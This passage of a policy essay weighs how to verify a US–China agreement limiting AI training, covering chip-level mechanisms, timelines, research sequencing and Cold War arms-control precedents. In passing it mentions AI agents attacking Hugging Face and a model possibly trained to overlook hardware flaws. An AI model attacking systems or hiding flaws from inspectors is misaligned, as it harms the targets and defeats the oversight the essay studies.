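| Change | Fits existing chips? | Practitioner's estimate | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Yes | A few weeks to 2 months | 1–3 years for operating licences |
| Extra board component | Only as a plug-in | A few months if simple | No direct estimate |
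| Network tap | Yes | No estimate | 1–2 years for sensors of this type |
| Retrofitted FlexHEG | Yes | No estimate | 1–3 years |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Yes | No estimate | 1–6 years |
| New chip design | No | More than 2 years | 2–5 years, including replacing most older chips |

The firmware estimates differ so much partly because they cover different tasks. Engineers might write and distribute an update within two months, but a treaty needs one that a state can't easily bypass. Scher and Thiergart think licences on current chips are very unlikely to be secure against a state unless inspectors also use measures such as cameras.

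Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates. They also assume political will comparable to America's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so their figures are more useful for a crash programme than for today's small research field.

They thought in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one type of retrofitted FlexHEG in less than two years. Those two years have passed, and Amodo has made progress but is still well short of a finished FlexHEG. Besides its pilot on a single rack, it is working on other parts of a larger system, including power analysis and a way to wipe a chip's memory. The estimate could still be right, because it assumed a level of effort that nobody has provided.

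If a well-funded project began in January 2027 and took one to three years, it would finish between early 2028 and early 2030. Expert attackers might then find flaws that required a redesign. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the current boom in data-centre construction, but that no longer looks achievable.

NVIDIA's release schedule also limits how soon a chip-level change could ship. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (August 2026) reported that NVIDIA had begun shipping its Vera Rubin generation. The next generation, Feynman, is due in 2028. The practitioner thought Feynman was the earliest generation that could include such a change, and only if NVIDIA could accept it immediately.

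It may already be too late to get a hardware change that takes more than two years into the first Feynman chips. If work started in January 2027, the change would not be ready until 2029, though it might still be included in Feynman chips made later in the production run. Simple board changes could probably be ready for the first Feynman chips, and firmware could be installed on Rubin chips after they had been sold.

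### Location checks for exported chips

American lawmakers may require one simple check much sooner. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters verify the location of advanced AI chips to stop smugglers from taking them to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that in early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill.

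The act's original text required location checks within 180 days of it becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

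As drafted, the act would also let companies comply through inspections or their own attestations, so it might not put a new signal into every chip. For companies that do use signals, one method that works on existing hardware is to time how long a chip takes to answer a server. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have demonstrated this method on H100s.

Scher and Thiergart estimated that the same method would take two to four years, compared with the act's 180 days. They were considering a state that might extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location. A check that a state could defeat might still catch many smugglers.

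The act also directs the US Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, but it doesn't require the controls a FlexHEG would provide. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the act, quotes a clause saying that the act must not be read as requiring a kill switch. The act could give chipmakers practice at installing checks on a large scale, but China may be reluctant to base a treaty on a system the United States created to keep chips out of China.

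### Replacing the chips already in use

Suppose that every AI chip sold after a certain date is verifiable, and that the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor of k each year. If nobody retires any older chips, their share of the total after t years is:

share = k⁻ᵗ

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the world's total AI computing power has recently grown roughly threefold a year. If that continued, older chips would provide 33% of the total after one year, 11% after two and 4% after three. If the total only doubled each year, they would provide 12.5% after three years.

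Petrie and Aarne use a similar idea to estimate how long built-in FlexHEGs would take to become widespread. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs. Based on research by Epoch, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in January 2027, FlexHEGs would become widespread between late 2030 and late 2034.

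But older chips stop being useful in this sense only because frontier training runs keep getting larger. If a treaty limits the size of those runs, older chips will still be powerful enough to break it. 2% of the leading AI chips in use today could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week, and they could still do so in 2032.

A treaty might also slow the replacement of older chips. If companies can't carry out larger training runs, they may buy fewer new chips, so older ones would make up a larger share of the total for longer. Built-in security would therefore work best alongside a plan for the older chips.

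The two governments could retrofit existing AI servers. If each server holds eight chips, the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch counted would fill about 2.5 million servers. If each team could fit devices to ten servers a day, a thousand teams would need about 250 working days, assuming that factories had already made the devices and operators let the teams in. Scher and Thiergart expect that mass-producing the necessary monitoring equipment could itself take months or years.

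Governments could also gather the older chips at fewer sites and guard them with seals and cameras, or pay owners to destroy them. The longer governments wait, the smaller the share of the world's AI computing power that would be lost by destroying the older chips. If the total triples each year, that share would be a third after one year but only 4% after three. Inspectors would still have to find the chips for any of these methods to work.

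Export controls make it harder to replace chips in China. According to Eastland, NVIDIA told investors that it had stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it could legally sell there. Adding security features to new NVIDIA chips therefore wouldn't do much to replace China's existing stock with secure chips. Chinese manufacturers would have to adopt similar features, or inspectors would have to retrofit chips made by several companies. Taps and other external devices have an advantage because they depend less on a particular chip's design.

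If the total computing power of unverifiable chips triples each year, and a secure design narrowly misses one chip generation and has to wait two years for the next, there will be nine times as much unverifiable computing power to retrofit, guard or destroy. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by adding a secure, updatable processor before governments agree on the rules it will check. Engineers could update the rules later, but they couldn't add the processor to chips that had already left the factory.

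## Can work on the slow methods wait until a first deal is signed?

The September essay that compares an AI emergency to the Cuban Missile Crisis argues that most of the work on proofs of training and tamper-proof hardware can wait until after a first deal, even though both would take years. Its reason is that many more people will be available to do the work after the deal than before.

### The case for waiting

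In the essay's scenario, the US president becomes alarmed about superintelligence and calls an emergency meeting. Over the next two to four weeks, the government decides what it wants and reaches an interim deal with China, gaining about three months. The deal puts strict conditions on the few data centres large enough to train a model capable of recursive self-improvement. The two governments check compliance with spies, satellites and inspectors, and they put up with clumsy, intrusive methods because the alternative is no deal. Meanwhile, the US government spends heavily on better verification, which later supports a durable deal with more countries.

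The essay thinks that an interim deal could expand the field from fewer than 100 people to between 10,000 and 100,000.

If a first deal brought 10,000 people into verification research, early work on the slow methods would be a poor use of scarce researchers. Suppose 50 people spend the next two years on cryptographic proofs of training. The larger workforce could match their 100 person-years in less than four days. If the 50 worked instead on inspection procedures and chip counts, they would improve the first deal, without which the 10,000 might never arrive.

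### Would governments use only familiar tools?

Officials probably wouldn't rely on a new cryptographic protocol in the first few weeks, when they may have only a fortnight to advise a president.

But the essay makes an exception for tools that national security officials have already deployed and understood. It also suggests assuming that a government needs a few months to trust any sophisticated check. If the deal lasts three months, officials who first hear of a method on the day of signing will be ready to trust it about when the deal expires. They therefore need to learn about the method before the signing, even if it is unfinished. For this reason, IFP wants the US government to take part in developing verification from the start. It also wants the intelligence agencies to help test the pilot projects by attacking them.

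IFP admits that American involvement could make other governments trust the technology less, but it considers speed more important. That may be right for a first prototype, but for a treaty, winning the other side's trust can take longer than the engineering. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it didn't take effect until 1990, partly because the US government doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Amodo cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a model for AI.

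American and Chinese engineers could run similar joint tests before either government agreed to limit anything, and a large budget after a deal wouldn't replace years of this kind of contact. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust. IFP suggests using the official AI dialogue to start talking about which technologies each side would accept.

### Would the people and money arrive?

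The essay's model is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. The US government provided about $4.6 trillion in relief during the pandemic, and the essay notes that a tiny fraction of this would far exceed everything ever spent on AI verification. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025. A government frightened enough to restrict its own leading companies would surely spend more than that.

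Funding for the slow methods might not continue after a first deal. In March 2022, leaders in the US House of Representatives dropped $15.6 billion of further COVID funding from a spending bill while the pandemic was still going on. An interim deal that seemed to be working could weaken the sense of emergency in the same way, just as the research reached its expensive stages.

Putting so many new people to work would also be difficult. If the field grew from 100 people to 10,000, each experienced person would have 99 newcomers to guide. A thousandfold increase, to 100,000 people, would make the field nearly as large as the Manhattan Project at its peak, when most of the project's workers were building and running plants rather than doing research.

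Many of the newcomers would have useful skills, especially in computer security, but many of the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said the problem differed from their usual work. A bank protecting its computers can normally trust the company that designed the chips, or at least the company that runs the data centre. Under a treaty, a government could order the designer, the manufacturer and the operator to cheat together. The newcomers would have to learn which of their usual assumptions no longer held.

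They would need equipment too. IFP calls access to advanced AI hardware a major bottleneck, since one server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. If 10,000 people worked in teams of 20 and each team had its own rack, the 500 racks would cost at least $1.5 billion. A government in a crisis could afford that. If the interim deal left large data centres partly idle, researchers could borrow their racks instead. Hardware is therefore a bigger obstacle for today's small teams than it would be after a deal, but experienced people would be scarce in both periods.

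### Could AI systems do the work?

AI systems might make up for some of the missing experts. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. If models did as well on verification, a few experienced people could direct a great deal of work.

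Rivals could most easily trust the results they can check independently. One example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification. Baker and colleagues describe it as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex designs, but they expect AI could make it cheaper. A small, simple program can check a finished proof, so Chinese engineers wouldn't have to trust the American model that wrote it. They would still have to make sure the specification covered everything that mattered.

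Much of the other work has no such check. If an American model examined a chip design and found no flaws, China would have to consider that someone had trained it to overlook one. China could check the design with its own model, but if that model were weaker, it might miss a flaw that the American one had hidden. And after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials in both countries might hesitate to let similar agents write the software meant to keep AI within limits.

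The interim deal could also hinder verification research. It would aim to stop the most capable models from doing certain kinds of AI research, so negotiators would need an exemption for work on verification and a way to tell whether anyone was abusing that exemption.

### Steps that more people can't shorten

A project's serial time is the time it would take however many people worked on it. Government money let the companies in Warp Speed make doses before the trials had finished, but volunteers for the first two vaccines still had to wait three or four weeks between injections, and the regulator wanted about two months of follow-up after the second. The United States was able to authorise the first vaccine within a year of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence partly because researchers had already spent years on mRNA and on related coronaviruses. So Warp Speed is good evidence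 that money can speed up the last stages of a project, but it isn't an example of waiting for an emergency before starting the research.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new verification device would take today's researchers four years. Of this, 2.5 years are serial, such as waiting for a factory to make prototypes and then waiting for testers to finish before fixing what they find. The other 1.5 years are divisible, such as writing software for different types of chip. With *n* times as many people, the programme would take:

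time = 2.5 + 1.5 ÷ n years

With ten times the staff, the programme would take 2.65 years. With a hundred times the staff, it would take 2.5 years and about five days. A thousand times the staff would save only another five days, so the programme would still last about ten times as long as a three-month deal.

Now suppose that today's researchers start at once and the deal is signed two years later. If they have done half of each kind of work by then, a workforce a hundred times larger would need another 15 months. If they have concentrated on the serial steps, six months of serial work would remain, and the larger workforce could finish all the divisible work in five more days. The essay's forecast of a huge workforce is therefore a good reason to leave the divisible work until later, but also a reason to do the serial work now.

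Researchers can't always choose the order, because they have to build a prototype before anyone can attack it. The result also depends heavily on how much of the work is serial. If only three months of the four years were serial, a hundred times the staff could finish in about three and a half months, and waiting would cause little delay.

### Where the serial time comes from

Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots, then expert attacks, then manufacturing, and this sequence is one source of serial time. Governments in a hurry could overlap the stages by starting to manufacture devices before testing finished, as the vaccine makers did, but they would be gambling that any flaws found later were in the software. An update can fix a software flaw in thousands of installed devices, but a weak enclosure or a badly designed processor might mean replacing all of them.

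Testing happens in rounds. Testers break the device, engineers repair it, and the testers try again, partly because a repair can introduce a new weakness. If a device needed four rounds of three months each, testing would take a year. A second team of testers might find more flaws in each round, but it would still have to wait for the engineers' repairs before starting the next one.

IFP proposes a competition that could get through some of these rounds before a deal. Each team would receive a small cluster of AI chips, drawing less than about a megawatt, and the teams would make mock agreements about how to use the chips. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught, or proved that another team had broken one. IFP concedes that the contestants would almost certainly be less dangerous than a real intelligence service. But they could still find the easier flaws, so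 the best government testers could focus on the harder ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) lists six measures that probably need substantial work in advance. The list includes FlexHEGs and jointly trusted data centres because both involve years of engineering. The data centres might also require years of collaboration between the two governments.

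A third measure is a chip that can answer users' questions but is too inefficient at training to be worth using for a forbidden run. Inspectors could worry much less about a data centre if they knew it contained only these chips. Scher and Thiergart think such a chip would take at least two years to develop and test, and manufacturers would then have to produce enough to supply a substantial share of the world's computing power. The idea may also prove impossible, because a capable state could move the operations the chip handles poorly to other chips, or invent a training method that didn't need them. A funder could pay for a study of whether the idea can work before paying anyone to design a chip.

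Two more measures are to keep track of existing AI chips and of the supply chain that makes new ones. Both need little research but get harder with delay. A dealer can easily say who bought a chip last week, but after three years and several resales, inspectors may have to trace it through companies that no longer exist. Scher and Thiergart suggest following resales closely, requiring large computing companies to report where their data centres are, and offering small owners tax breaks to keep their chips in large shared sites. They also advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where inspectors would struggle to gain access. The September essay agrees that work on chip accounting should happen now.

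The last measure is to protect model weights from theft. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so a state that stole a dangerous model's weights before the deal could run copies on unmonitored chips. Later spending couldn't reverse the theft. Scher and Thiergart warn that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years. IFP says that no commercial AI data centre is close to that standard, but it cites a RAND estimate that a small demonstration site would cost $37 million to $50 million and could use existing hardware. This work would be useful to AI companies even without a treaty, so a verification fund needn't be its main funder.

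### Would the first deal last long enough?

Covering the two and a half years in the example would take one three-month deal and about nine renewals. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all nine succeeded would be 39%. At 80% each, it would be 13%. In practice, the chances would not be independent. After several renewals, governments might come to treat renewal as routine, or they might grow tired of it.

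A long freeze would put pressure on both governments. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so he wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade. Beijing might accept staying behind for three months but not for three years. Letting China catch up during the deal would ease that problem but create another in Washington. The September essay's rough guess is that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped, so America's lead could be gone well before a 30-month programme finished.

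The familiar checks would also become less reliable. IFP reports that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year, faster than the threefold rate in MIRI's draft agreement. At the tenfold rate, a dangerous training run that needs 100,000 H100s on the day of signing would need 10,000 a year later and 1,000 after two years, few enough for satellites to miss. Efficiency might improve more slowly if the deal restricted research as well as training, but then inspectors would have to check the research too.

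Some people who favour a slowdown want it to last much longer. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which superintelligence would arrive over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would stop dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available, which might make a long halt easier for the public and companies to accept.

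If the first deal lasted ten years, researchers could start on the slow methods after the signing and have plenty of time. The argument for waiting is therefore more convincing to someone who expects a long first deal than to someone who expects the essay's three months.

### Simpler rules and a middle course

Some readers of the essay have suggested ways to verify a deal with less technology. One is to choose rules that inspectors can check by eye, such as a ban on the fast network cables that connect racks of chips for large training runs. Inspectors could see whether the cables are there without learning anything useful about the model. Scher and Thiergart's limit on links between groups of chips relies on the same idea but allows slow connections.

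This reader acknowledges that the ban would still let a country use its chips to research better algorithms, which would gradually undermine the ban. But it would allow time to build checks that reveal less or to persuade governments to accept more intrusive ones. Governments would begin with the checks that reveal the least information and add others as they became willing. A modest rule like this might be easier to renew than a strict one, but efficiency gains would limit how long it remained useful.

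Another reader finds the case for waiting fairly compelling but would exempt work that states could use soon after a first deal. This reader would build a sturdy prototype for checking inference now, but not a cryptographic proof of training. That seems sensible, because engineers are already piloting inference checks on a single rack, which would give a large new workforce a working design to test and copy. For proofs of training, the workforce would start with a list of unsolved problems instead.

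A third reader, who likes the essay's picture of the crisis, could think of only a couple of weeks of preparation. That estimate is surely too low if the preparation includes a chip register and inspection procedures that both governments have rehearsed. But some near-ready tasks may depend on officials who aren't yet interested, and an engineer who designs network taps may not be much help with a diplomatic briefing. Moving everyone to the urgent work would then waste some of their time.

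### What can wait

Mass production of verification devices can wait, because nobody yet knows which rules they will have to check. Most of the work of adapting software to every type of chip and data centre can also wait, since hundreds of teams could do it in parallel.

Work on faster zero-knowledge proofs can also reasonably wait, because a burst of money and competition can speed it up. IFP cites the ZPrize contests, which paid out more than $4 million and made various cryptographic tasks between 2.3 and 11.3 times faster on average, and up to 150 times faster in one category. Even an elevenfold gain would leave proofs of training about a thousand times slower than the training itself, so a small team working on them now is unlikely to change what a first deal can include. Companies that want these proofs for commercial use will fund some of the progress anyway.

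Chip records and the protection of model weights can't wait, because later work can't recover lost records or take back stolen weights. The first physical prototypes of taps and enclosures, and the first few rounds of attacks on them, shouldn't wait either. Engineers from both countries also need to find out which components each side would refuse to trust, before anyone builds a device around them. Someone also has to decide which claims the devices should verify. Amodo says it needs guidance from governments and companies on which claims matter most, because some of its tools can check only one claim.

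Few of these early steps need a large staff. One competent team can build a first prototype about as quickly as ten, and a handful of specialists can find flaws in it, such as a seal that comes off with a heat gun. A funder who expects the later surge could fund a few such teams and leave the rest of the work to the people who arrive after the deal.

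## What would that work be worth if the chance of an agreement came later?

A prototype that misses the first deal is still useful if governments negotiate again. AI might progress more slowly than many people in the industry fear, so leaders might have little reason to act before the 2030s. An interim deal might work well enough for both sides to keep renewing it. The first talks might fail, and an accident years later might revive them. Or one of the countries might get a leader who wants an agreement. A new American president will take office in January 2029, for example.

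These routes would leave researchers in different positions. If AI progressed slowly, they would have plenty of time but perhaps little money, because few people would be frightened. A renewed deal would bring money and access to data centres. After failed talks, they would at least know which checks each side had refused. A new leader might want results within months, so the tools would need to be nearly ready.

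Three of these routes have Cold War precedents. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers for five years, and both kept observing the limits after the agreement expired in 1977. Talks on a nuclear test ban collapsed in January 1962, but the Cuban missile crisis that October revived them. Soviet leaders resisted foreign inspectors for decades until Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, let them in.

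### The test ban and the late discovery

In 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to verify a nuclear test ban. Only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had taken place by then, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). The scientists recommended 170 monitoring posts, which they thought could identify 90% of underground explosions of 5 kilotons (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT) or more.

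More research initially made a ban look harder to verify. Within months, data from new American tests suggested that the network would reach 90% only above about 20 kilotons. An American physicist also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Some of the pessimistic estimates were badly wrong. In 1959, a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the real number was about zero.

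The US government responded by raising its spending on seismology from about $0.7 million a year to about $18 million. By 1962, this research had lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above the size that mattered from 100 a year to about 40. The United States had wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory in 1961, but by late 1962 it would accept eight to ten. In April 1963 it proposed seven, according to an official history held by the LBJ Library (2025). The Soviet Union had offered two or three.

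The difference between three and seven inspections was significant. In February 1963, the head of the US arms control agency expected 40 to 50 unidentified events a year and thought intelligence might explain up to half of them, according to a note by the CIA director (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum for the File*). Suppose that 24 events remained unexplained and three were secret tests. If inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test, three inspections would have a 34% chance of catching at least one, and seven would have a 66% chance.

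The two governments couldn't determine from seismology which chance was good enough. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on military strategy, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. But when the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev refused to allow any, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, so they no longer needed inspections.

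The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty could move quickly because they already had a draft. Britain and the United States had proposed a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Eleven months later, that draft became the treaty with few changes.

Seismologists were already close to solving the problem of underground tests. Earthquakes and explosions both send waves through the Earth's interior and along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as strong as an explosion's, so comparing the two kinds of wave can show which one occurred. Researchers published important evidence for this in 1963, too late for the talks. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s, seismology had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

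An earlier discovery might have made a complete ban possible. Soviet negotiators argued in 1962 that each country's own instruments were sufficient, and if American experts had agreed, the two sides would have had much less to argue about. But the US Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted to continue testing to stay ahead in nuclear weapons, and their opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate.

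The following decades support the sceptics. Apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s, governments didn't return to the verification of a complete ban until 1994. In the meantime, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Poor verification may have helped prevent a complete ban in 1963, but governments still didn't agree to one in 1970, when verification was good.

The history of the test ban also gives some support to leaving the slow work until after a first deal. Richards and Zavales conclude that the greatest improvements in monitoring came after the 1963 treaty, when seismologists were monitoring real underground tests. The Joint Chiefs had made better monitoring one of their conditions for supporting the treaty. The first deal therefore helped improve verification, but a complete ban took another 33 years.

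### Twenty years of preparation

When negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban began in 1994, scientists had been preparing for them since the 1970s. On 22 July 1976, the UN-linked disarmament committee in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect underground tests together. Console's *The GSE Story* describes how the group designed a system for sharing earthquake data and tried it out in 1984. In that first trial, participants mainly exchanged measurements taken from seismic recordings.

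By 1 January 1995, the group was running a third trial at full scale while diplomats were still negotiating. Ringdal (1996) judged that seismic monitoring was the best developed of the treaty's four planned monitoring technologies, largely because of the group's work. Governments adopted the treaty in September 1996, less than three years after the negotiations began.

This is the best historical example of research that started long before anyone knew when a treaty would need it, but it doesn't show that the work had to take twenty years. A progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1991) records the group's 32nd formal session in August 1991, so it had met about twice a year. A more urgent programme might have finished much sooner. The members also did much of their work between sessions, in their own countries' institutes, so each country had experts who understood the system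 when the diplomats needed them.

A similar group of American and Chinese engineers could start with chip records. They could agree on a format, exchange some records from ordinary data centres, and test whether each side could find errors the other had planted.

The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes, and the treaty has never come into force. But governments built most of its monitoring network anyway. Research also continued after the signing. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) said that verification still needed a vigorous research programme.

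### A treaty without inspectors, and a check without a treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) relied on verification tools that already existed. After two and a half years of negotiation, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in May 1972. One limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the other was the five-year agreement on launchers. Neither allowed inspections. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, each country would monitor the other with its own intelligence systems, mainly satellites, and both promised not to interfere with each other's systems.

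SALT I therefore looks like a success for near-ready methods. But both countries had been operating satellites for more than a decade by then, and "intensive research" had gone into verification without access to the other side's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The governments had paid for the satellites to spy on each other and would have done so without any prospect of a treaty. AI companies likewise have their own reasons to protect model weights.

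Relying on satellites limited what SALT I could cover. A satellite could count missile silos, but it couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried. So the agreement limited launchers, and both countries fitted more warheads to the missiles they were allowed to keep. SALT I also required them to keep negotiating, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites only after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

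Researchers have since designed a way to check a warhead without revealing its design, though no treaty has yet required such a check. In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. An inspector would fire neutrons through a warhead and count how many reached each of several detectors. These counts would normally reveal secrets, so the owner would hide them by giving each detector a starting count.

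Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish with a count of 1,000. If a genuine warhead would send 300 neutrons to one detector and 450 to another, the owner secretly starts them at 700 and 550. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape, while a fake leaves some counts too high or too low. The owner could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare several identical sets of detectors, and the inspector picks at random which set to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on one that both sides accept as genuine.

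Researchers have demonstrated the idea with metal cubes in place of warheads. It has gone unused for twelve years, but a future treaty could still use it, because neutrons will pass through a warhead in the same way in 2040. A device designed for today's AI chips is much less likely to work with the chips of 2040.

### Would an early design still work?

The physics of nuclear explosions didn't change between 1958 and 1996, so a recording of a 1965 test could still help seismologists in 1995, and each new test added to what they knew. Work on AI verification may not stay useful as long, because AI hardware and training methods change within a few years. A tap for optical fibre doesn't fit a rack that connects its chips with copper, and a proof designed for ordinary training may not cover reinforcement learning.

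If a design loses a fraction d of its usefulness each year, the share left after t years is:

share = (1 − d)ᵗ

If the work lost 30% of its value each year, 49% would remain after two years and 17% after five. At 10% a year, 81% would remain after two years and 59% after five. Nobody has measured these rates for AI verification, and the loss wouldn't be smooth, because one new chip generation could suddenly make a device useless.

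Some work should last much longer than the rest. Software that reads the internal signals of a particular NVIDIA chip might need rewriting for the next one, but the formula for how many training segments to sample doesn't depend on the chip. Methods for detecting a broken seal, knowledge of how testers defeated earlier devices, and working relationships between the two countries' engineers should also remain useful. A funder who expects a late agreement should favour the longer-lasting work, or set aside money to update the designs that will go out of date quickly.

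Researchers can also plan for changes they expect. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals to work under four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. Proposals that work under these assumptions are less likely to become obsolete, but they will probably take longer to build than ones that assume today's conditions.

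Harack and colleagues expect hardware checks to stay relevant because AI will continue to depend on specialised chips. That is plausible, but the rule being checked could still become obsolete. By 2032, more efficient algorithms might let developers stay below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and still train models far more dangerous than any the negotiators had in mind.

Nuclear arms control had this problem too, because the United States and the Soviet Union could obey the SALT I limits on launchers while adding thousands of warheads. An early AI verification tool will therefore be worth more later if engineers can change what it checks, for example by lowering a limit or counting inference as well as training.

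### Do better tools make leaders more willing?

Early verification work would be useful if a chance for an agreement came later, but Harack and colleagues think it could also help create that chance. They compare governments to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain from cooperating but each fears the other will cheat. Good verification reduces that fear, so a deal that was out of reach becomes possible. Scher and Thiergart similarly write that effective verification could be a "catalyst" for agreements. Shih and colleagues say more cautiously that it "could expand the scope for cooperation" between the two countries.

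The historical evidence for a catalyst is weaker than it looks. Harack and colleagues cite a study by Toivanen to support the example of the INF Treaty, and Scher and Thiergart cite the same study. New ways of checking missiles may well have helped, but Gorbachev's willingness to admit inspectors was at least as important, and better equipment doesn't explain why he was more willing than his predecessors.

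War on the Rocks argues that better monitoring can even make a government less willing to agree. A Verifier that measures a data centre more closely also learns more about the data centre's other work. Regular reports from the chips might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of faults might show how reliable a country's computing power is. The Verifier could store this information and analyse it years later with more capable AI. Khrushchev had a similar worry. According to Burr and Montford, he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

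The article's proposed solution is "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected country check what leaves the site. Nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined state. If it is, it will probably require the slow methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs or taps whose output both sides can read. The article is therefore a reason to be wary of monitoring that collects more data and to fund research on checks that reveal less.

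A simple model shows when such research could change a government's mind. Let B be what a government thinks it would gain if both sides kept a deal, L what it would lose if the other side cheated undetected, p the chance of that happening, and S the cost of the secrets it would reveal. If staying out of the deal is worth zero, the government should sign when:

(1 − p) × B − p × L − S > 0

The table uses invented figures, with L fixed at 40. The weak check misses cheating 25% of the time and reveals nothing. The intrusive check misses it 10% of the time and has a secrecy cost of 6. The discreet check misses it 12% of the time and has a secrecy cost of 1.

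| Gain if both comply (B) | Weak check | Intrusive check | Discreet check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −7.8 | −7.3 | −3.2 |
| 10 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 20.6 |

A government that sees little to gain from restraint won't sign an agreement, however good the verification tools are. War on the Rocks makes this point when it says verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects its lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage may not even want to exchange warnings about large training runs. At the other extreme, a badly frightened government will sign even if only the weak check is available. Choussat and Khoja take a similar view in AI Frontiers, where they write that a slowdown can begin whenever politicians are ready.

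Verification tools determine whether there is a deal only in the middle row, where leaders are interested in one but not desperate for it. Kennedy and Khrushchev may have been in roughly that position in early 1963. If the next chance for an AI agreement comes in a crisis, leaders will probably accept clumsy checks. If it comes because progress has been slow or a new leader is open to talks, leaders will be less afraid and care more about protecting secrets, so a discreet check that took years to develop could determine whether they reach a deal.

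A public demonstration would be the most direct way to test whether verification tools make governments more willing to consider an agreement. Suppose American and Chinese engineers verified a training run that neither country considered secret, and both countries' security agencies tried and failed to cheat the system or to learn anything from it beyond the result. If officials then began to discuss limits they had previously dismissed as impossible to check, the claim that tools increase willingness would look much stronger. If they found new reasons to refuse, the lack of tools probably wasn't what had stopped them.

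## How should a limited research budget be divided when the date is unknown?

A funder deciding how to spend one more dollar has to guess when governments will want an agreement and what others will do if the funder does nothing. A simple model can show how much each guess matters.

### A small model

Suppose there will be at most one governance window. It opens early with probability *p*, late with probability *q*, and otherwise never.

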